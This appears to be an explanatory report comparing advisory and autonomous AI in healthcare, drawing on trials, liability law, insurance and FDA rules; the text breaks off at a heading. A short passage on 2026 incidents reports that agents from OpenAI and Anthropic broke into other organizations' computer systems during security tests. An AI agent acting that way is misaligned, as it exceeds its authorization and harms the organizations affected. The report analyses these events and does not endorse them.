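Advice might fare better when people ask for it, since it then arrives when they want it. Two randomized trials tested this by using the same software to give advice automatically or on request. In *Electronic alerts versus on-demand decision support to improve dyslipidemia treatment*, van Wyk, van Wijk and colleagues (2008) assigned 38 Dutch general practices to receive automatic alerts about patients' cholesterol, the same support on request, or neither.

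| | Alerts | On request | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients needing screening who received it | 65% | 35% | 25% |
| Patients needing treatment who received it | 66% | 40% | 36% |

The practices that had to request advice did not do significantly better than practices that received none. A doctor who doesn't realize that a patient is due for a test has no reason to ask about it.

The other trial, *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision* (2008), followed 28 primary care doctors for six months. The software looked for problems such as wrong doses and risky drug combinations. Half the doctors saw its warnings only when they requested a review. The other half saw warnings automatically but could set how serious a problem had to be to trigger one.

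| | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the software found | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Problems the doctors saw | 41 (0.9%) | 668 (10.3%) |
| Prescriptions changed, as a share of problems seen | 31 (75.6%) | 81 (12.1%) |
| Prescriptions changed per 1,000 problems found | 7 | 12 |

Doctors acted on 76% of the warnings they requested, six times the rate for automatic warnings. But they requested so few that the on-request version left more than 99% of prescribing problems unchanged, and automatic warnings still changed more prescriptions. The acceptance rate alone would therefore make the on-request version look more effective than it was. Neither version reduced the overall number of prescribing problems.

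Which version is worth more depends on how much of a burden each dismissed warning is. Suppose each changed prescription adds 6 to a version's value and each dismissed warning subtracts 0.5, as in the hospital example. The requested version is then worth about 41 per 1,000 problems and the automatic version about 30, because doctors dismissed 587 of the automatic warnings. If a dismissal subtracts only 0.3, the automatic version is ahead by 48 to 41, so advice that appears automatically needs to be easy to dismiss.

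Even when advice arrives without being requested, its timing affects whether people follow it. In BETTER CARE-HF, a trial of prompts to prescribe an underused heart failure drug, cardiologists got either an alert during the patient's visit, a monthly message about several patients, or neither. They newly prescribed the drug to 29.6% of patients in the alert group, 15.6% in the message group and 11.7% in the group without prompts. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Visit Volume and Effectiveness of Electronic Tools to Improve HF Care* (2023), the alerts had the greatest effect among the cardiologists with the most patients. The Kaiser doctors said they were less likely to accept alerts when running late, but busy doctors may also have more to gain from a timely reminder.

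### Advisory products that people choose to open

Advice that people ask for looks more successful as a business than it does in these trials. UpToDate, a medical reference service, has sold subscriptions to hospitals and individual clinicians since the 1990s. OpenEvidence, which uses AI to answer clinical questions from the medical literature, is free to American clinicians and earns money from advertising. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is free for drivers.

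People open these products because they already have a question. Looking up the dose of an unfamiliar drug replaces a slower search, whereas dismissing an alert is extra work. Navigation combines requested and unrequested advice, since the driver asks for a route once and the app then announces each turn. Following the directions adds almost no work because the driver has to steer anyway.

These products show that people will readily use advice, but they are weaker evidence that buyers prefer it to autonomy. The popularity of a free product is little evidence of what users would pay for it. UpToDate's customers do pay, but they are usually choosing it over a textbook or a colleague, not over an agent that treats the patient. Navigation will be a better test as driverless taxis spread, because travelers will then be able to choose between following directions and having the car drive them.

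Advice pushed to users can also sell even when they dislike it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), 22 clinicians and staff at a Boston hospital discussed its pop-up alerts. Clinicians complained about false alarms. Some of the people who oversee the alerts preferred too many to too few, partly for fear that a missed problem would harm a patient or lead inspectors to cite the hospital. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. Few of the invited clinicians agreed to an interview, so those who did may have had unusually strong opinions. Still, the hospital evidently had reasons to keep alerts that clinicians mostly ignored.

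Users thus seem to prefer advice they request, but unprompted advice seems to change their behavior more. A vendor selling to individual professionals should probably build a tool they will want to open, but a hospital that wants fewer missed screenings needs one that gives advice without being asked.

### Quieter alerts

A hospital in Seoul tried to make unrequested advice less annoying by showing drug warnings as a line of text beneath the order instead of in a pop-up. Doctors could ignore the text without clicking anything. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analyzed 2.7 million of these warnings issued over 18 months and found that doctors overrode 61.9%, toward the low end of the 49% to 94% range in earlier studies.

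The study had no comparison group, so the warnings' design may not explain the advantage. The warnings appeared while doctors were still typing and disappeared once they revised the order, so some apparent acceptances could be corrections the doctors would have made anyway. The advantage also shrank over time. Overrides began to rise more quickly after about a year, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

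Other evidence suggests that interruptions do some good. *Interrupting providers with clinical decision support to improve care for heart failure* (Blecker, Austrian and colleagues, 2019) compared interruptive and non-interruptive versions of the same advice, assigning patients by whether their record number was odd or even. The interruptive version was associated with better care, even though clinicians responded to only 1.7% of the alerts. The software produced a median of 14 alerts per hospital stay, so a doctor who dismissed the first 13 and acted on the last would have a response rate of only 7%. Doctors may also have acted later without using the alert's buttons. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* likewise found that clinicians were much more responsive to interruptive alerts about smoking. Postponing an alert didn't save them time, partly because it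 came back.

Removing pop-ups may save little paid time. Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large health system in which clinicians on the hospital wards spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 pop-ups. That is less than five seconds each, and less than half of one full-time job in total. The figure probably understates the burden, since a doctor who loses track of a thought needs more than five seconds to recover it. Fewer pop-ups would also irritate doctors less, but that wouldn't let the hospital cut staff.

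### Advice that people can check or adjust

Clinicians often say they want to know where a recommendation comes from, and *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) suggests adding scientific references to build trust. The evidence that this changes behavior is mixed. Kawamoto and colleagues report that tools were about as effective with citations as without them, and that stronger wording didn't help either. In *The effectiveness of computerized clinical guidelines in the process of care* (Damiani, Pinnarelli and colleagues, 2010), tools that explained their reasoning had 14.8 times the odds of success, but the true multiple could be anywhere from 0.9 to 224.

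One possible reason is that references address a doubt few doctors have. A doctor who ignores a reminder about cholesterol probably accepts the research behind it but may doubt that it applies to a frail patient with four other diseases. *Barriers and enablers to implementing and using clinical decision support systems* (Chen, O'Bryan and colleagues, 2022), a review of 33 studies of clinicians' experiences, lists poor handling of patients with several conditions among the main barriers. In the direct comparisons that Van de Velde and colleagues collected, using more of the patient's own data improved adherence by 6.2 points, though this figure comes from a single trial. A tool that displays the facts it used, such as a kidney test from last week, would also let the doctor see quickly whether it has missed something.

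Letting people change advice may increase acceptance more than explaining it does. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts for money and choose between their own judgment and an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some control but not to have needed much.

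A vendor could use this finding by, for example, letting a planner move a sales forecast by at most 5%. That limit would have prevented the very large upward adjustments that hurt the manufacturers Fildes and colleagues studied. It would also have blocked large corrections that planners had good reason to make, so it suits software that is usually right. A product that accepts only small changes also leaves most of the decision to the algorithm. The planner feels in charge of a nearly automatic process, and the company still pays for the planner's time.

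### When accepting takes one click

Even a doctor who agrees with a recommendation may have to close the alert, find the right screen and enter the order. One clinician interviewed by Khan and Schnipper said that the best alerts "bring up the order for you." Few older tools did this. Only 11% of the studies that Damiani and colleagues reviewed involved software that let the user order a recommended test by clicking "OK."

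*Facilitated lipid management using interactive e-mail* describes a trial, with 14 doctors and 276 patients, of e-mails that made it easier for doctors to act on advice about cholesterol drugs. Each e-mail covered one patient, and doctors could review and act on nine e-mails in less than 15 minutes. In an interim analysis, 15.3% of the patients in the e-mail group started a statin or got a higher dose, compared with 2.3% of the others. The e-mails also reminded doctors about these patients, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from making it easier to act. The researchers had not yet measured whether the patients' cholesterol fell.

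A default order reduces the work further because it is already selected when the screen opens and stays selected unless the clinician removes it. Agreeing takes no effort, so a clinician can accept the order without reading it. If 95% of default orders go through, the hospital can't tell how many of them a clinician considered. It could find out by putting a few wrong defaults into simulated cases and counting how many clinicians remove them.

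Default orders are close to Level II autonomy in the American Medical Association's scheme, where the software acts unless someone stops it. A clinician still signs the prescription, but one who signs without reading it leaves the decision to the software.

Software can also raise acceptance by making refusal harder, but someone who accepts advice just to avoid the trouble of refusing it isn't checking it. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that warned doctors against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. To override the alert, doctors had to enter and confirm a specific diagnosis or contact the pharmacist. They abandoned 57% of the orders, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called them with the same advice. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

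For less dangerous decisions, this kind of obstacle can be worthwhile. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hospital where software blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 tests unless doctors called the laboratory. They called about only 3% of the blocked orders, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the time doctors spent on the phone. The software effectively decided the other 97%, so it had bounded autonomy even if the hospital bought it as decision support.

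Some tasks hardly need a person to approve each action. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital in Heidelberg that often had to switch new patients to the drugs on its own list, and found that one in five of these substitutions was wrong. The hospital developed software that could make the switch automatically in 91.6% of 202 cases, without any errors. Asking a person to confirm each of those switches would have added work and, judging by the earlier error rate, possibly mistakes, so that person's time would be better spent on the other 8.4%.

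### How far usability can close the gap

The hospital example gives a rough idea of what these improvements are worth. The table keeps the autonomous version's value at 7.00 per case and assumes that automatic delivery raises uptake by 22 points. That is generous, since the 22.2 points in the direct comparisons were for adherence, not uptake. The other changes are also invented.

| Version of the advisory tool | Advice used | Value of advice | Autonomy's lead |
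|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2% | 1.72 | 5.28 |
| Easier to notice | 56.4% | 3.17 | 3.83 |
| Easier to notice, and nurses catch 80% of errors instead of 50% | 56.4% | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Easier to notice and carry out, with the cost of using advice cut from 3 to 1 | 90% | 7.15 | −0.15 |
| The same, but nurses stop checking | 90% | 6.25 | 0.75 |

Making advice easier to notice raises both its use and its value, but in this example that doesn't make the tool competitive. Better checking adds little when nurses still ignore almost half of the advice. Only the version whose advice is also easy to carry out beats an autonomous agent. It does so narrowly, and only if nurses still catch at least 42% of the errors. A vendor who speeds up approval by discouraging nurses from thinking about the advice could reach 90% uptake and still lose to an agent.

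The best design would make routine recommendations quick to accept and slow the user down when something looks wrong. A nurse could confirm a normal insulin dose with one click but would have to look at the glucose readings before confirming an unusual one. But an agent could also use software that identifies unusual cases to determine when to stop, just as it could use the traffic-light ratings.

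The hospital still needs the nurse after all of these changes, and a nurse who must be available for the next recommendation is hard to reassign. Suppose the autonomous version frees labor worth 3 per case, which raises its value to 10. If nurses always used the advisory tool, spent no time approving its recommendations and caught all its errors, it would also be worth exactly 10. So for a buyer who can really save that much labor, even perfect usability would only make the advisory tool as valuable as the autonomous one.

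## Whether liability and insurance can shift demand

Better usability can at most make an advisory tool as attractive as an agent that saves a lot of labor. Liability could do more by making the agent more expensive. If someone had to compensate every patient whom an autonomous program harmed, paying a nurse to approve each dose might look cheap. But courts can also hold the nurse responsible for following bad advice, which may lead both the nurse and the hospital to prefer a product that doesn't involve the nurse.

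### One dosing error in two products

Suppose the insulin program calculates a rate of 20 units an hour for a patient who needs 2. In the advisory version, a nurse sets the pump to 20 without noticing the mistake. In the autonomous version, the program sets the pump itself. Either way, the patient's blood sugar collapses, causing brain damage.

The patient could sue for negligence. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), patients in the United States and Germany generally have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. With the advisory version, this is a fairly ordinary claim, because a careful nurse would probably have questioned a tenfold overdose. The hospital would usually pay, because hospitals are liable for their staff's negligence.

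With the autonomous version, no nurse made the decision, so the patient would have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing, installing or monitoring the program. That would be hard if the program had worked well for years. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes two proposals that would make the patient's case easier. Courts could treat the program like an employee, whose mistakes the hospital pays for, or rule that a hospital can't delegate its duty of safe care to a machine.

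The patient could also sue the vendor under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove the defect but not carelessness. American courts have not traditionally treated standalone software as a product, according to Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability*, so the patient may have a better chance if the program came built into the pump.

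Having a professional between the maker and the patient often protects the maker from liability. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) explains that under the American "learned intermediary" doctrine, a drug company must warn doctors, but not patients, about a drug's risks, because doctors have the knowledge to weigh those risks for each patient. Vendors of advisory tools can make a similar argument, but the vendor of an autonomous pump couldn't. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a case about heart-screening software. The license left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters.

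This protection has limits. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a badly designed screen in drug-management software had misled doctors, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH). A vendor whose advisory program displays "20" instead of "2.0" might face the same argument.

Few courts have decided such cases. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) analyzed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and concluded that patients may struggle to bring a claim, let alone win one. A hospital therefore has little evidence for comparing the legal costs of the two insulin programs.

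### When it matters who pays

Whether the hospital or the vendor pays for injuries often makes little difference to sales. Suppose the autonomous program seriously harms one patient in every 100,000 doses, and each injury costs an average of $200,000 in compensation and legal fees, which works out to $2 a dose. The hospital will offer up to $2 less per dose for the program if it has to pay, and the vendor will charge up to $2 more if it has to, so the hospital's total cost is roughly the same either way.

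If nurses using an advisory version caught half of these errors, liability costs would fall from $2 to $1 a dose. That saving is a real advantage for the advisory version, but it comes from the nurses catching errors and would be the same whoever paid.

Hospitals and vendors can also change who pays for losses through their contracts, which is why Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate their licenses carefully. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise expect the company that builds a model and the company that deploys it to agree by contract on how to share losses.

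A legal change has more effect when it increases total liability. If only one in four patients injured by the autonomous program can win compensation, liability costs 50 cents a dose, and patients bear the rest of the harm. A rule that let all of them win compensation would add $1.50 a dose. In the earlier comparison, advice that nurses used 90% of the time became the better buy only if autonomy's cost rose by $1.65, so this rule would almost close the gap if it left the advisory version's costs unchanged.

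Costs that nobody can predict or insure deter buyers more than predictable costs with the same average. A small vendor can promise to cover every claim, but one $50 million judgment might bankrupt it and leave the hospital as the only defendant with money. Hospitals may therefore avoid a product whose expected losses they could easily afford.

Liability works differently when it falls on someone who didn't choose the product. A doctor who fears being sued over a program's advice can't ask the vendor for a discount, because the hospital negotiates the price and keeps the savings. But the doctor can stop using the program or accept whatever it recommends.

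### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether doctors face less liability when they follow AI advice or when they reject it. About 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg, or an unusual dose, 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

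Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
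| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave a particular dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose. A doctor who gave the standard 900 mg scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended 4,500 mg. A doctor who gave 4,500 mg scored 5.09 with the AI's support and 3.87 without it. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised the score more than giving the standard dose, which added 0.68 points.

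Among the Americans surveyed in 2023, agreement with the AI added only 0.42 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies differed in how they recruited people and worded the question. The main pattern held in all three of the newer groups. Participants judged rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it, but judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally.

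Radiologists seem to face a larger penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't involve AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it. A hospital that buys an accurate advisory tool may therefore make its doctors easier to sue, because each correct warning they dismiss is evidence against them. The doctors in Liberati's interviews who feared that software records would be used in legal disputes had reason to worry.

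Two changes reduced the blame. When the AI had also missed the bleeding and participants learned how often it missed abnormalities, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. A newer experiment with 282 people varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if they read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already on it. That fell to 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after the warning. A vendor can publish error rates at little cost, but a second reading takes up a specialist's time, so this legal protection would make the advice more expensive for the hospital to use.

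Participants in all these experiments knew that the patient had been harmed, so the experiments couldn't show how often following the advice would prevent harm. Most real malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The medical experiments also didn't test autonomous AI, where no doctor makes the final decision.

A study by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They asked 199 Americans to divide the blame for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked participants to divide the blame again. Depending on the method of calculation, in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of all of it going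 to the company.

This could be expensive for victims. A few American states bar anyone who is even 1% at fault from recovering anything, so a person with a $100,000 injury could get nothing where other states would award $99,000. The finding also suggests that making a product autonomous doesn't automatically shift the blame to its vendor. However, the accidents in the study included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, and people may be less inclined to blame a hospital patient.

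Blame can also depend on who carries out the act. In some conditions in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants put more blame on whichever had done the hacking in the story, the person or the AI. If jurors think about medicine in the same way, they would blame a nurse more for setting a pump than for watching it set itself.

### Current law in Europe and North America

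The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive classifies software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The patient with the insulin overdose would have to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the vendor had been careless.

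The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. A court must presume a defect if the vendor refuses to hand over relevant evidence, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, which a tenfold overdose might well be. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

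These rules apply to both advisory and autonomous software, and they weaken the protection a vendor gets from having a professional between its software and the patient. If a defect and someone else's mistake both contributed to an injury, the maker still owes the patient full compensation. The vendor of the advisory program therefore couldn't avoid liability by blaming the nurse, although national law might let it recover part of the money from the hospital. Under the directive, courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court could reasonably extend this to a nurse who stops checking after approving 500 good recommendations.

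The directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from its definition of a product, so a vendor of advice, unlike the vendor of an agent, could argue that a recommended dose is only information. This argument will probably fail when a program has calculated the dose for a particular patient, because the directive covers software that causes damage when it runs. The directive also treats some informational services, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, as components of a product. Courts haven't yet settled the question.

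The directive will have less effect on office work. It entitles people to compensation for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for business, and loss of data not used professionally. A company whose AI purchasing agent orders $80,000 worth of the wrong parts would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. Iong explains that the directive would have reduced what patients had to prove when claiming damages from AI developers. Each country's law still largely governs negligence claims against hospitals and doctors.

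Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (enacted by AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much others were at fault. The law doesn't create strict liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove carelessness or a defect. It mainly stops companies from gaining a legal advantage by removing people from a decision.

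Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's 2026 law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, and that it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their share of the fault. Because material influence is enough, a company can't avoid the law just by having a manager approve the software's recommendation.

Companies can also be liable for advice they give customers directly. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger in British Columbia asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, an argument the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission." The member saw no reason for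 customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The airline had to pay even though the chatbot only gave advice and the passenger bought the tickets himself. This was a small-claims decision, so it has limited influence on other courts, but it shows that a human decision protects a vendor much less when the human is a customer with no special knowledge. The same may be true of health chatbots. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room*, written from the defense lawyer's side, doubts that a disclaimer would be enough if a chatbot gave bad guidance about whether to seek emergency care.

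### Insurers' exclusions and cover for agents

Companies usually insure themselves against lawsuits, but some insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

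These exclusions don't clearly favor advisory tools. Verisk's clauses apply when generative AI was involved, whether or not it acted alone, so a business can lose coverage for a chatbot that recommends an action as well as for an agent that takes it. Advisory tools would gain an advantage if, for example, a hospital's malpractice policy covered decisions that a nurse had approved but not those that a program made alone. The hospital would then have to pay for the autonomous program's rare disasters itself.

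Other insurers see agents as new business. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. A policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it wouldn't pay for a single error if the chatbot was performing as well as before. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them.

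This kind of cover probably helps agents more than advisory tools, because it replaces an uncertain loss with a premium that a buyer can budget for. It may help agents with bounded autonomy most, because an insurer could charge less for an agent that has to ask before spending more than $500, much as car insurers give discounts for safety equipment. The best evidence would be a comparison of premiums for the advisory and autonomous versions of the same product, but insurers don't seem to have published one.

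### The 2026 incidents and inquiries

Agents damaged AI companies' reputations in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such cases, all during security tests that Anthropic had wrongly connected to the internet.

Official inquiries followed. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its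 models. On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month.

Developers can therefore expect to pay more for what their agents do, but it is less clear that buyers will. The incidents happened in the developers' own tests, not in a customer's business. A developer would probably spread the cost of lawyers and fines over everything it sells, including chatbots that only give advice. Advisory tools would gain an advantage only if regulators, courts or insurers imposed the cost specifically on agents.

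Weak evidence suggests that buyers noticed. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of firms that expected to keep human approval jumped in August, just after Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30. But the timing could easily be a coincidence, because different people answered each month.

### Which product liability favors

If vendors were strictly liable only for autonomous actions, they would have more reason to sell products that are at least nominally advisory. A vendor could escape strict liability by adding a button for a nurse to press before each dose. If the nurse presses it every time without looking, the patient is no safer, but the product now counts as advisory and the nurse may be sued instead. Nguyen and colleagues cite the scholar Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where the nearest human operator absorbs too much of the responsibility.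 Lawmakers could prevent this by also making vendors liable for defective advice, as the EU has done, but vendors would then have less reason to make their products advisory.

Some proposals would instead push buyers toward autonomous products. The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and colleagues suggested that makers of autonomous AI should be liable for harm when clinicians use it properly, while clinicians should remain liable when the AI only assists them. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* describes a similar idea, in which the doctor is responsible for the AI's work as for a medical student's. Under such rules, a doctor who uses the autonomous product as instructed is protected from liability, while one who uses the advisory product is liable for its mistakes. At least one maker of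 autonomous eye screening has accepted liability for its product.

A hospital gains less from this arrangement than its doctors do, because the vendor will charge for taking on the risk. The hospital still benefits if the vendor can bear the risk more cheaply, which is plausible. A vendor with 500 hospital customers has better data on how often its program fails than any one hospital does, and it can spread a large loss across all of them.

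Liability can also change how people use advice. If jurors punish doctors for disagreeing with AI, more doctors will follow its advice, and Tobia and colleagues conclude that the law may even encourage them to use AI. That would help vendors of advisory tools, whose main problem is low use. But a doctor who agrees with the AI out of fear isn't checking it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have strong reasons to go along with AI, since wrongly disagreeing with it could count against them later. He expects patients to undergo unnecessary scans and tests as a result.

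In the hospital example, the advisory tool is worth 6 per case when nurses follow every correct recommendation and catch half of the errors. If fear of a lawsuit stops them from ever overruling the tool, its value falls to 5, while the autonomous version is still worth 7. The hospital would then be paying nurses to approve recommendations without catching any errors.

A rule to help advisory tools would therefore have to protect people who reject a tool's advice. For instance, if a nurse rejected a recommended dose and wrote a short note at the time explaining why, a court could accept the note as evidence of reasonable care. The vendor would remain liable for defective advice, and the nurse would have less reason to accept a dose that looked wrong.

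## Whether procurement, approval and payment rules can shift demand

Governments can influence demand without waiting for someone to sue. Regulators decide which products vendors may sell, public agencies decide what to buy, and insurers decide how much to pay a clinic for using a product. Rules that reward good advice could help advisory tools compete with agents, but if a rule only requires a person's approval, a vendor can comply by adding an approval button to an agent.

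### Advice that vendors can sell without permission

Under American law, some decision support software isn't a medical device, so vendors don't need the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software has to meet all four of these requirements, illustrated with the agency's own examples:

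| Requirement | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyze images, signals or patterns | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Works from medical information | Matches a diagnosis to a treatment guideline | Analyzes a CT scan |
| Supports a professional's judgment without directing it | Ranks treatment options for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
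| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice | Shows how a patient's details match a guideline on kidney failure | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing what influenced the suggestion |

The last requirement comes closest to rewarding useful advice. The FDA recommends that vendors meet it by having the software list the data it needs, explain in plain language how developers built and tested the algorithm, and flag missing or unexpected values. These features should help a clinician notice a bad recommendation. But the vendor only has to make a review possible, and it keeps its exemption even if a doctor accepts every suggestion within a second.

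The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician probably won't have time to review the advice. It also says automation bias gets worse under time pressure, citing only a 2004 aerospace conference paper. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

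The insulin program from the hospital example would probably not qualify for the exemption, because it recommends one specific rate and a patient in intensive care can't wait long for a correction. If it used a continuous sensor, it would also fail the first requirement. Its vendor would then need to satisfy the FDA whether a nurse or the program set the pump. The same is true of software that warns of sepsis or reads X-rays, even if it only advises. The exemption therefore helps advisory tools mainly in tasks where people have time to think, which is where these tools were already most competitive.

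The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for software that recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Vendors therefore don't have to add alternatives that nobody should choose. A single recommendation is also quicker to accept, whether or not the user has thought about it.

The exemption may matter more for language models. By July 2025 the FDA had authorized over 1,200 AI devices, none of which used a large language model, according to *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*. More recently, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiplied. A company that wants to sell a language model to doctors therefore has a strong reason to present it as a source of information. This gives advisory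 tools an advantage, though it could disappear once the FDA authorizes a vendor's autonomous model.

### What approval adds to the price of autonomy

Software that diagnoses or treats patients without a clinician's review can't use the exemption. The first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that in its developers' trial of 900 patients, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The trial finished in 2017, and the FDA authorized the system in April 2018 through its process for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices.

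Approval is mostly a fixed cost, so its effect on the price depends on how many cases the vendor can spread it over. Suppose trials and paperwork for an autonomous product cost $20 million more than launching an exempt advisory tool. Over 10 million cases, that adds $2 per case, enough to cancel autonomy's lead of $1.65 in the hospital example when nurses use 90% of the advice. Over 100 million cases, it adds 20 cents per case. Approval rules are therefore likely to protect advisory tools most in small markets, such as software for a rare disease.

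The FDA may tie its requirements more explicitly to autonomy. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI and requested public comments (FDA, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm an error could do. Software that sets an insulin pump's delivery rate would be rated riskier than software that suggests one. The FDA's paper doesn't specify how much more evidence a higher rating would require.

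It also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the vendor monitors it closely afterward. That would probably help agents most, because it would replace part of a large early expense with a cost that grows with sales. Vendors can't rely on any of this yet. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, although *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

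### Medicare and computer-aided mammograms

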